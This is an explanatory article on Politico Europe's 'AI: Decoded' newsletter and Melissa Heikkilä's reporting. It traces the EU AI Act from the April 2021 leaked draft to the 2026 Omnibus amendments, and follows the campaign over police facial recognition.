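# Politico Europe's "AI: Decoded" newsletter under Melissa Heikkilä, 2021 to 2022

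## The newsletter, its author and the Brussels it covered

"AI: Decoded" was a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence policy from Politico Europe, the European edition of the American political news organisation Politico. Melissa Heikkilä wrote it while the European Union drafted and then began to negotiate the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Heikkilä moved to the magazine MIT Technology Review in May 2022, when the European Parliament and the Council, which amend and adopt EU laws, were still working out what they wanted to change. The act came into force in August 2024.

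This account draws on independent reports about Politico and Heikkilä, official documents, and work that Heikkilä published elsewhere, but not on the newsletter's own issues. It is therefore unclear whether a story that Heikkilä broke in a separate Politico article also ran in the newsletter, and any description of the newsletter's tone or favourite subjects would be guesswork.

### Heikkilä's route to the AI beat

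Heikkilä earned a degree in communication and media studies at the University of Helsinki and started out in Finnish journalism, at the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat and as a reporter and news anchor for the broadcaster Yle. In October 2017 they joined The Economist, where they wrote for the Europe, finance and international sections and became an assistant news editor. Talking Biz News, which covers job moves among business journalists, listed stories on Finnish happiness and Swedish gangs among Heikkilä's most-read of 2018.

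Politico Europe then hired Heikkilä to cover technology, starting in August. The notice gives no year, but it was most likely 2019, because the notice refers to 2018 as past. In that first Politico job, Heikkilä covered digital tax, the gig economy, consumer policy, data and emerging technologies. Most of these subjects concern how companies should be regulated, so Heikkilä came to AI from regulation, with some experience of following how Brussels makes it.

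Talking Biz News then announced that Heikkilä was now covering artificial intelligence for Politico and would anchor the weekly "AI: Decoded". They would work from London and travel to Brussels regularly, as far as the pandemic allowed. The arrangement was odd, since Britain had left the EU at the start of 2020 and no longer had a vote on the main law Heikkilä would cover. The announcement is undated. Its mention of the pandemic places it in 2020 or later, and no dated source narrows that down.

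Janosch Delcker, a Berlin-based journalist, became Politico's full-time AI correspondent in January 2018. According to Delcker, this made Politico the first major publication in the world with such a post. *Delcker to exit Politico* (Thompson, 2020) reported that Delcker would leave at the end of November 2020. Neither Delcker nor Thompson mentions "AI: Decoded", so it is unclear whether Delcker or anyone else wrote the newsletter before Heikkilä, and whether Heikkilä started on it that December.

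According to Talking Biz News, Heikkilä was at MIT Technology Review from May 2022, where they became senior reporter for AI, and then at the Financial Times as artificial intelligence correspondent from 27 January 2025. The move to MIT Technology Review changed Heikkilä's readership. Politico's professional subscribers paid to follow laws line by line, whereas *A quick guide to the most important AI law you've never heard of* (Heikkilä, 2022), published on 13 May 2022, introduced the AI Act to people who, judging by its title, didn't know of it. The guide opens with harm that AI systems were already causing: wrongful arrests, incorrect grades for students and financial ruin. It adds that women, marginalised groups and people of colour often bear the brunt of the errors, and then introduces the law as "the mother of all AI laws".

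Heikkilä published that guide within about two weeks of starting the new job, so most of the knowledge behind it must date from the Politico years. The emphasis on present harms may also date from then. But a magazine for general readers would want that kind of opening anyway, so the guide is weak evidence of how Heikkilä had framed the same law for specialists.

### Who paid for policy news

Politico Europe launched in Brussels in 2015 as a joint venture between Politico and the German publisher Axel Springer. In August 2021, Axel Springer agreed to buy the whole of Politico for about $1 billion. Politico Europe publishes ordinary political journalism, which is free to read and funded by advertising and events, and Politico Pro, a subscription service for people whose jobs involve policy.

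The best account of that business is Digiday's *Half of Politico Europe’s revenues come from paid subscriptions*, from April 2018, which put the subscription share at just under half of revenue, up from 30 percent in 2016. Politico then sold twelve Pro products, each covering one policy area, such as agriculture, transport or technology. Prices ran from €7,000 a year to the low six figures, depending on the number of users and policy areas. A large proportion of subscribers were lobbyists, trade association staff and companies' government affairs staff. Nirvi Shah, who edited the service in Europe, told Digiday that the goal was "to make ourselves totally indispensable".

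Newsletters were central to how Politico sold its paid service. Digiday's earlier article *Politico expands subscription service in Europe* described how the company usually launched one. Politico sent a new policy newsletter out free for two months, added alerts and longer stories halfway through, and then asked readers to pay. The transport newsletter began this way with 8,000 recipients. It is unclear whether "AI: Decoded" did the same or stayed free to advertise the paid service. A service overview by Politico (2021), which survives on a British government procurement site, lists technology among the Pro coverage areas but has no separate entry for AI.

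The same overview shows what Politico believed subscribers thought worth buying. It lists legislative tracking for the EU, Britain, France and Germany, directories of policymakers and their staff, comparisons of how members of the European Parliament vote, and the documents attached to each law. Those documents include official papers from the Commission, the Council and the parliaments, as well as leaked ones "obtained by POLITICO", so leaks were part of the advertised product. In a description for the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership*, Politico said Pro lets professionals be "predictive and proactive".

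Reading a draft early can be worth thousands of euros because changing the text after publication requires persuading far more people. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications is one example. The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so AI systems for it must meet set requirements. If the firm learns of this from a draft weeks before publication, it can argue for a narrower definition or a lighter duty with the officials still writing the text. If it learns on the day of publication, it has to find members of the Parliament to propose the change and a majority to pass it, or persuade a national government to fight for it in the Council. A campaign group that wants a stricter rule is in the same position, usually with less money for subscriptions.

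*The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes how American technology firms tried for years to change the AI Act. Companies with that much at stake are a natural market for a weekly newsletter on AI policy, but that doesn't mean they shaped its content.

### How an EU law is made, and where drafts leak

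Most EU laws pass through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, and the directly elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers can each amend it. Both must approve an identical version, so either can stop a law. Three institutions therefore work on drafts before the public sees a settled text, and drafts can leak from any of them.

The Commission starts work on a proposal long before publishing it. Officials consult interested parties and the public, gather expert reports, and write an impact assessment, which analyses the planned measure's likely effects on the economy, society and the environment. The European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020) mentions two further internal steps: inter-service consultation, in which other departments comment on the draft, and meetings of the cabinets, the commissioners' personal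 staffs. The College of Commissioners, with one member from each country, then adopts the proposal, either after a discussion or by written procedure. By then many officials have seen the draft, including some in departments that would have written it differently. A draft of the AI Act leaked at this stage in April 2021, shortly before the official version was published.

A leak is probably most useful to a lobbyist at this point, because the Commission can still change the text without asking anyone else. Once the proposal is public, the Commission may still alter or even withdraw it until the Council has taken its first formal position, but a commissioner who rewrites it has to explain why.

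The Parliament gives each proposal to one of its committees, or to several if their subjects overlap. One political group then gets the file and names a rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's report on it. Other groups may appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the file for them. The rapporteur first proposes changes in a draft report. Other members add amendments, the committee votes, and the full Parliament adopts a position.

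Many people handle the drafts. Besides the rapporteur and the shadows, the European Parliament's handbook lists the committee secretariats, the political groups' advisers and the members' own assistants. They work for rival parties, and someone who expects to lose an argument in a closed meeting has a motive to continue it in the press. A reporter who knows the assistants by name has a fair chance of being the one they call. Unpublished drafts matter to outsiders because the rapporteur can still drop a clause without a vote and without losing face.

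The Council works in parallel, mostly out of public view. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a working party of national experts first examines the technical side of a proposal. Sensitive or political points go up to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to the ministers. The country holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency chairs the talks. The governments often agree on a "general approach", a joint political position that shows the Parliament where they are heading, before the Parliament has voted on its own position. Every new version of the text must go to all 27 governments, and each may share it with several ministries, so it can leak from many places.

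One of the best-documented leaks of the AI Act came from this part of the process, in early 2024, well after Heikkilä had left Politico. A consolidated text appeared online while governments were still deciding whether to accept it. A Council official confirmed to Tech Monitor that it was an unofficial version, compiled by experts from the Council and the Parliament in technical discussions. The member states had two weeks to study the text before their ambassadors voted, which the official called "exceptionally long". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, France was considering whether it could gather enough countries to block the law, hoping to win concessions on foundation models, the large models behind general-purpose AI. Anyone who had the leaked document in those two weeks could see which clauses were under discussion and knew of at least one government that might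 be receptive to objections.

Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet in trilogues, informal talks that the Commission also attends. The rapporteur leads for the Parliament and the presidency for the Council. A trilogue deal isn't binding until the Parliament and the Council formally approve it, but in practice the negotiators settle the final shape of the law there. The procedure allows up to three readings, with a conciliation committee at the last. The Council of the EU reports that more than 85 percent of laws pass at the first reading or the start of the second, and the European Parliament says that every file in its 2019 to 2024 term did. A company or campaign group that misses the early drafts therefore cannot count on a later reading to seek changes.

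The first reading has no deadline. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) gives an average of 13 months for files that finished at that stage between July 2019 and December 2022. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so at that pace it would have finished in May 2022, the month Heikkilä started at MIT Technology Review. Trilogues on the Act had still not begun when Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings in February 2023.

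## Reporting the AI Act from leaked draft to negotiation

On 14 April 2021, a week before the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, Politico ran a story about a leaked draft, *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence*. Heikkilä (2021) reported that the Commission planned to ban some uses of AI and to keep other systems out of the EU unless they met its standards. Companies that didn't comply could face fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of their turnover.

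For most companies and public offices, the important part was the list of uses the Commission would permit but treat as high-risk. Heikkilä named algorithms that scan CVs, assess creditworthiness, hand out social security benefits, handle asylum and visa applications, or help judges make decisions. Many of these were already in use in Europe. The Commission would welcome AI that streamlines manufacturing, models climate change or makes the energy grid more efficient. It called its approach "human-centric". Heikkilä explained the plan as a path between the United States, which largely let its technology companies do as they liked, and China, which was using AI for state surveillance.

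### From the draft to the proposal

The proposal the Commission published on 21 April included all five of the high-risk uses Heikkilä had named. Its list made one exception that mattered to lenders, for credit-scoring systems that small providers put into service for their own use.

The bans are harder to compare. Techzine's *Europe plans strict rules for artificial intelligence*, a short report on Politico's story, described the draft as targeting systems that manipulate human behaviour and social scoring, the rating of people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or personal characteristics. The published text, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), covers both. It bans AI that uses subliminal techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability, to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause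 physical or psychological harm. It bans social scoring by public authorities when the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. It also bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions that campaigners against facial recognition wanted removed.

Techzine also mentioned fines for companies that use automated tools to surveil people, but the published proposal has no general ban on surveillance. Techzine's summary is too vague to show whether the Commission dropped one. The terminology had settled by the time the proposal was published. Heikkilä's article also described the banned uses as "high-risk", whereas the published proposal uses that term for systems that stay legal.

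The clearest change was in the fines. Morrison Foerster's *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines of up to 6%* (2021), a law firm's summary from the day of publication, gives the maximum as €30 million or 6 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The leaked draft had set it at 4 percent, the same as the top fine under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum therefore rose from €40 million to €60 million. The higher maximum applied to banned uses and breaches of the rules on data, while most other breaches kept the 4 percent limit. The leaked draft may already have been out of date when Politico got it, so the Commission didn't necessarily make the change in the last week before publication.

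### How the proposal works

The proposal takes its method from EU product safety law, which governs products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Before selling a product, a manufacturer makes sure that it meets set requirements and puts the CE mark on it. After the sale, the manufacturer answers to national market surveillance authorities. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision on the marketing of products.

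A developer's duties depend on what the system is for. A few uses are illegal. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet the requirements. For some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, the only new duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output. Developers of systems such as spam filters and video games have no new duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, puts the vast majority of AI systems in this last group.

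A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration and border control, and the courts. The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, but only within those eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as the uses already listed.

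If a firm sells a supermarket chain software that ranks job applications, the software is high-risk because the list includes systems for "screening or filtering applications". The firm, which the proposal calls the provider, must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. One might be that the software marks down people with gaps in their employment, many of whom were caring for children.

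The training data must be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that no real collection of old job applications is likely to fully meet. If the chain mostly hired men as managers in the past, software trained on those decisions may learn to prefer men, so the firm must check the data for possible biases. Data protection law otherwise tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as applicants' ethnic origin, but the firm may process it for this check, only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

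Before selling the software, the firm must also test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Its instructions to the chain must state how accurate the software is and how it performs for the groups of people it will be used on. A recruiter at the chain must be able to ignore or reverse a ranking, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

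The firm would then have to show that the software meets all these requirements, in a procedure called conformity assessment. For hiring software, the firm could do this itself, without prior review by an outside body, by checking its own quality management and documentation against the law. It would then sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the system in a public EU database, after which it could start selling.

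After that, the supermarket chain, as the "user", must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs. If the system seems to present a risk, the chain must stop using it and tell the firm. If the chain substantially modifies the software or markets it under its own name, it also takes on the provider's duties. The people whose applications the software ranks have almost no role in this process.

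### The case for the design, and its critics

In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, the European Commission defends this design as proportionate. The law would put burdens on a system only if it is likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights, and would leave other systems nearly alone. The Commission also argues for one set of rules across the EU, because some governments were already considering their own and a company selling in several countries would otherwise have to follow several laws.

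The Commission had consulted the public in 2020 and received 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from businesses and their associations and 160 from civil society. A large majority of respondents agreed that existing law had gaps or that new law was needed. Their answers support having a law but are little evidence of whether this was the right one.

The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius agree that different rules for different levels of risk make sense, but they think the ban on manipulation would have little practical effect. A Commission official had illustrated the ban with an inaudible sound that pushes truck drivers to drive dangerously long shifts, and with a talking doll that leads children into dangerous games. The scholars call these examples close to "fantastical".

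Harm from manipulation, they argue, often builds up gradually, without any single event serious enough to prove. The ban also requires intent, which few vendors would admit to, and a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. Where the ban applies, it adds little to existing EU law on unfair commercial practices.

The harm test keeps the ban on distorting people's behaviour from covering a good deal of ordinary advertising, which it could otherwise do. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point to Canadian privacy law, which instead sets the limit at what a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A test like that would be less predictable for companies, but it could catch slow harm that the Commission's version misses.

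They are also puzzled that the ban on social scoring covers only public authorities. A private company that controls deliveries, telecommunications or transport can shut people out of things they need just as effectively. When a score leads to bad treatment, the vendor can blame the authority that used it, and the authority can say the score was only one factor in its decision.

Their worry about national laws is also broader. Under maximum harmonisation, an EU law sets both the minimum and the maximum level of protection, so national governments can't pass stricter rules. If the AI Act works this way, a country that wants stricter rules for hiring software might have no power to pass them. This is a drawback of the single rulebook, which the Commission presents as a benefit. Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how much protection the common rules give, which the Parliament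 and the Council had yet to settle in 2021.

They also worry about enforcement, and later scholars have found the same weakness in the finished law. Kaminski and Selbst write in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the institutions behind the Act focus on products in the market rather than on hearing cases about fundamental rights. They find that the Act contains no individual right of redress, although concern for individual rights was supposedly a major reason for the law.

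### The Parliament's draft report

According to the Council of the European Union, its presidency asked governments in October 2021 for written comments on the first 29 articles of the proposed AI Act, and 18 replied. The presidency then drafted a partial compromise that covered the bans, the rules for classifying systems and the high-risk list.

The Parliament's negotiators took longer. Politico Europe published a leak of their draft report on 21 April 2022, exactly a year after the Commission's proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, responded the same day with *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, which credits Politico but names no reporter. Heikkilä was probably still at Politico, but no byline connects them with the story.

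EDRi liked much of the draft report, which would ban predictive policing, at least for predictions about individuals. Organisations that use high-risk systems would have to inform the people affected, so the supermarket chain would have to tell applicants about its software. Public authorities would have to register the high-risk systems they use, and people would have ways to complain. EDRi said it had successfully pushed for the new duties on users of high-risk systems.

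EDRi objected mostly to what the draft report left out. Police could still use systems that predict crime in particular neighbourhoods, which EDRi said could increase discriminatory policing of poor and racialised communities. The draft did not ban emotion recognition or discriminatory risk assessments of migrants, and it made no changes on remote biometric identification. EDRi also wanted users to publish an assessment of each high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights, and people to have a right to an explanation. The final Act contains limited versions of both.

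Politico sold early access to documents largely to lobbyists, but in this case the campaign group EDRi published a detailed response on the day of the leak. The timing was good because the other members of the Parliament had not yet amended the text, and EDRi saw "still significant scope for change".

### Explaining the law in May 2022

About three weeks later, Heikkilä published the guide to the AI Act in MIT Technology Review. They described the law as the first to tackle AI's harms by regulating the whole sector, and wrote that it could set a global standard if the EU succeeded. They also warned that EU lawmaking can be "complicated and opaque".

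Heikkilä's account of how the law would work had hardly changed since the leak. It would still require extra checks for high-risk uses. But in April 2021 Heikkilä had begun with the EU's aim of preventing the worst uses of AI while still helping the economy. The May 2022 account began with what AI had already done to people, then introduced the EU, which "thinks it has a solution".

"Regulating the whole sector" is a slight overstatement, since the proposal did not restrict most AI systems. But a reader who remembered only the extra checks would have understood the core of the law.

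### What became of the law

The Act that came into force in August 2024 kept the 2021 proposal's risk levels and added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose AI on 2 August 2025. The rules for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

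Neither set will start on time, partly because the technical standards are late. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the bodies missed both dates. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

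The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators agreed on them on 7 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the rules for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The changes also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans are due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

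The European Parliament formally approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* dates the Council's formal adoption to 29 June. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the rules for listed uses would have begun to apply.

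The delay has not satisfied people who think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gained time. That is about right for hiring software. The European Commission's service desk for the Act still classes tools that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, and their makers have 16 more months to meet largely the same requirements. The changes are more substantial for machinery. Most of the Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply to it directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write AI requirements into the separate law on machinery safety.

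## The campaign to ban facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares faces on camera with photos of people the operator wants to find, and raises an alert when two seem to match. A camera at a station entrance can check every passenger, mostly without their knowledge. In late 2020, campaigners began pressing the EU to ban it in public places. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act gave them part of what they wanted, and the argument over the rest went on until December 2023.

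### What the proposal banned

The proposal's term, remote biometric identification, covers gait and voice as well as faces. *Facial Recognition* (2021), a collection of the relevant provisions from a research group in Grenoble, gives the definition as identifying people at a distance by checking their bodily traits against a database, without knowing beforehand whether a particular person will be there. This excludes border gates that compare travellers with their own passport photos.

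Police could not use live facial recognition in a publicly accessible place unless it was strictly necessary for one of three purposes. They could search for particular victims of crime, including missing children. They could use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They could also look for suspects in 32 types of crime, if the country's maximum sentence was at least three years. The EU had drawn up that list for the European arrest warrant, to speed up the handover of suspects between countries. It includes terrorism and murder, but also fraud, product piracy and trafficking in endangered plants. The Commission acknowledged that the need for live identification would vary greatly across the list.

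If police expected a murder suspect to pass through a station, for example, their country would need a law allowing live identification in such cases. The police would then have to convince a judge or an independent authority that the scan was necessary and proportionate, and limit it in time and place. In an emergency, they could start scanning and seek approval afterwards. Two people would have to confirm any match before the police acted on it. A country that passed no such law would keep the full ban.

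The ban had large gaps, which Christakis and Becuywe (2021) described in *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* after their research group organised a workshop with Microsoft. Police could still run facial recognition on recorded footage. The ban covered only law enforcement, so shops, stadiums and transport companies could still scan people live, as could a local council that wanted to speed up entry to a venue. A supermarket could check every customer against photos of known shoplifters without the permission police would need to look for a murderer in the street.

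These uses were still subject to rules. The GDPR already prohibits most processing of biometric data, and in February 2020 a French court relied on it to rule against facial recognition at the gates of two high schools. The proposal also classed all remote biometric identification as high-risk, so makers of these systems would need an outside body to check them unless they fully followed official technical standards.

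Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who presented the proposal, told reporters that the high-risk rules might not be enough when police identify people in public in real time, according to The Portugal News (2021). The proposal singles out live use because it can make a large part of the population feel constantly watched and leaves little time to check or correct a match before the police act. The second reason doesn't apply to recorded footage, but the first may, because someone deciding whether to join a protest has as much to fear if the police search the recordings a week later.

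### Reclaim Your Face

The EDRi-led campaign for a wider ban, Reclaim Your Face, began in November 2020. On 17 February 2021, EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together for a future* (2021) announced the campaign's main tool, a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official form of petition. The coalition then had 39 member organisations. The initiative needed a million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. If it had succeeded, the Commission would have had to meet the organisers and reply formally, but not to propose a law.

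Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* asked for a ban on "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses of biometric data that can lead to mass surveillance. The ban would bind companies as well as public authorities and cover online spaces. The organisers accepted that EU law already restricted such uses, but argued that its exceptions were too broad and that courts and regulators could only strike down systems one at a time. As an example, EDRi said that Italian authorities were trying to bring similar surveillance to other cities even though the system in the city of Como had been ruled illegal.

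The leak of the Commission's draft in April 2021, which Heikkilä reported for Politico, gave the campaign a specific text to oppose. In the press release *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission*, Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the Parliament, complained that the draft "obtained by POLITICO" contained no ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces. According to EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance*, 62 members of the Parliament responded to the leak by asking the Commission for such a ban.

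The proposal published a week later contained a partial ban, covering only live use by police. The campaign later claimed credit for it. The timing is consistent with that claim, but if the leaked draft was already out of date, the Commission may have added the ban before the leak.

Breyer's press release, issued the day before the proposal came out, also publicised a YouGov survey taken in ten EU countries in March 2021. In the survey, 55 percent of respondents opposed facial recognition in public spaces, as did 61 percent of those aged 18 to 34. Breyer's political group, the Greens/EFA, concluded that "a majority of Europeans" opposed biometric mass surveillance.

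That overstates the figure, because the 55 percent counts only respondents who took a position. If a fifth of the sample had no opinion, for instance, opponents would be 44 percent of everyone asked. The press release gives neither the share without an opinion nor the wording of the question. Opponents did outnumber supporters in the survey, by roughly 55 to 45.

The Commission's reading of public opinion was also imprecise. Breyer quotes its leaked draft as reporting that a "large majority" in the public consultation favoured a ban, new legislation or other limits on remote biometric identification. That majority would include anyone who wanted to abolish the technology or to license it. Christakis and Becuywe describe the answers on a ban itself as mixed.

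### The data protection bodies' opinion

The campaign gained much weightier support on 18 June 2021, when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion. The EDPB-EDPS *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people's faces, gait, voices, typing patterns and other features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context".

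The opinion's first objection is that these systems process the data of everyone who passes to find a few people, and nobody had worked out how to inform the others or let them exercise their rights. Its second is that the Commission's ban is too narrow, because identifying protesters from recordings can deter people from protesting just as live identification can, and a private security firm's cameras intrude on privacy as much as the police's do.

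The objection to the exceptions is more practical. Police in a large city are always looking for some suspects, so they could nearly always find a reason to keep the cameras running. The proposal required a separate authorisation for each use, with limits in time and place, which should prevent permanent scanning if judges apply it strictly. But a judge who considers one request at a time may find each reasonable, and the cameras would still be on most days of the year.

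The two bodies also wanted to ban systems that use biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, and most systems that infer emotions. Their opinion did not bind the Commission, but the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Data protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition* that the bodies are responsible for enforcing data protection law, so lawmakers were likely to listen to them.

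### The vote of 6 October 2021

The Parliament took its first position on police use in a resolution separate from the AI Act. Its civil liberties committee had approved the text in June 2021. When the full Parliament met in October, some members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group, tried to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance. They lost by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions, according to a tally Breyer gave the trade publication Biometric Update (*European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*). The Parliament then adopted the whole resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions.

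The vote left the text of the AI Act unchanged and did not require any police force to stop using facial recognition. The Commission had three months to propose legislation or explain why it would not. Some reports still called the vote a ban. Inside Privacy described a resolution "banning the use of facial recognition technology" by police in public spaces, although it explained in the next sentence that the underlying report was non-legislative.

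In its resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), the European Parliament asked for a moratorium, rather than a permanent ban, on police systems that identify people by their faces, with an exception for identifying victims of crime. The moratorium would end once the technology met fundamental rights standards, gave unbiased results, had strict legal safeguards and had proved necessary and proportionate. For gait, voice, fingerprints and other traits in public places, Parliament asked for a permanent ban. The resolution doesn't explain why it treats the most common form of biometric identification more leniently than the rarer ones.

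A separate paragraph asks the Commission to ban any biometric processing by police "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". How close this comes to the campaign's demand depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Someone who thinks a two-hour search for a kidnapped child at one station is not mass surveillance could vote for the paragraph and still support the Commission's exceptions.

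One of the resolution's arguments concerns error rates. Even a system that rarely makes mistakes can produce far more false alerts than correct ones, because almost everyone it scans is innocent. Suppose a system scans 100,000 people in a day, wrongly flags one in a thousand, and recognises all five wanted people who pass. The police get 105 alerts, 100 of them about the wrong person. Because more accurate software would reduce the false alerts, this argument supports a moratorium but not a permanent ban. The objection that people should be able to walk through a city anonymously would apply even to a perfect system.

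The vote mattered mainly as an indication of how Parliament might vote on the AI Act. According to *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021), the Socialists, the liberals of Renew Europe and the Greens voted unanimously for the resolution, while all but seven EPP members opposed it. If the three groups stayed united, they could outvote the EPP on the AI Act too.

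### The case for police use

The EPP's members agreed that AI must not encroach on fundamental rights, but thought a ban would give up too much. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian member, warned against throwing out "the baby with bathwater". Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, told the Parliament that it was "simply not true that we have to choose" between rights and protecting lives. Johansson cited the quick arrest in July 2021 of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, crediting it to "smart, digital technology". Rogal doesn't say that live facial recognition played any part in the arrest, so the example is weak evidence for the use in dispute.

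A better example for opponents of a total ban is a missing child. The child's photo can be in the system within minutes, every hour matters, and few parents would object to a camera checking faces at a station for an afternoon. A total ban would prevent this. Supporters of the ban have to argue that the benefit is too rare to justify the cameras, or that police who have installed them to find missing children will soon use them for other purposes.

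France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had told the Commission that facial recognition in public could be justified for security reasons under strict conditions. Governments also had a constitutional argument. Christakis and Becuywe report that participants in their workshop, who included Commission officials and police, pointed out that EU countries had given the EU powers over data protection but had kept national security and most of policing. The proposal reflected this by letting each country decide whether to use the exceptions, so the campaign could still win a full ban, but only one country at a time.

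Some people who wanted more protection also objected on legal grounds. In an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the law professor Lilian Edwards argued that the clause might sometimes be weaker than existing data protection rules. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation* summarises the concern that the AI Act could reduce protection under national laws if it stopped countries from going beyond its rules, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also feared.

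The proposal largely resolves this worry for live police use, since it expressly lets countries keep the full ban. Under the proposal, existing data protection law also continues to govern other uses. The worry is more serious for a country that wanted to ban, for example, live scanning by shops. The proposal would allow the sale of certified systems for such scanning, and a manufacturer could argue that a national ban obstructed trade in a product that met every EU requirement.

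### From a total ban to the final rule

According to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!*, both of the Parliament's lead negotiators said in May 2022 that they supported a ban, a few weeks after their leaked draft report had left the clause unchanged. The petition closed on 1 August with almost 80,000 signatures, about 8 percent of the million it needed. By then the coalition had grown to 76 organisations. It had refused to buy targeted advertising on social media, although all six initiatives that had ever reached a million signatures had used it.

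The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *The initiatives that did not reach the 1 million signature threshold* credits the campaign with contributing directly to the ban in the Parliament's later position. The forum exists to promote such petitions and draws on the campaign's own accounts, so it is hardly neutral. Still, the negotiators changed their position quickly, and the campaign had been meeting members who worked on the legislation. The campaign probably helped, though its influence came much more from lobbying and allies than from signatures.

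On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, with 499 votes in favour. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) describes a total ban on live biometric identification in public, for companies as well as police. The Parliament would also have banned identification from recordings, except by police with a judge's authorisation. An EPP attempt to remove or weaken the live ban failed. The Parliament voted separately on several of the biometric provisions, which passed by margins of 38 to 94 votes.

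The Council wanted wider exceptions and weaker safeguards than the Commission had proposed, although Germany and Austria openly disagreed. In the December 2023 deal, the Parliament gave up its unconditional ban on live facial recognition. Amnesty International blamed pressure from the member states and said no safeguards could prevent the harm. A later investigation, which Biometric Update covered in *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, named France as the main force behind the Act's exemptions for police and national security.

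The final rule is close to the Commission's proposal, with tighter conditions. Live identification by police in public places is illegal unless national law allows it for one of three purposes, which are searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing terrorist attacks and serious, imminent threats to life; and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. The list of crimes was cut from 32 types to 16, with fraud and product piracy among those removed, and a listed crime must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

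Under Article 5 of the Act, police must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, though in urgent cases they may register it later. They still need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, whose decision is binding.

An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, argues that the final text could still widen police powers. The text allows the police to identify a "targeted" person, a vague term that may include people who are not suspects in any investigation. Whether it does will depend on how carefully national laws define the term.

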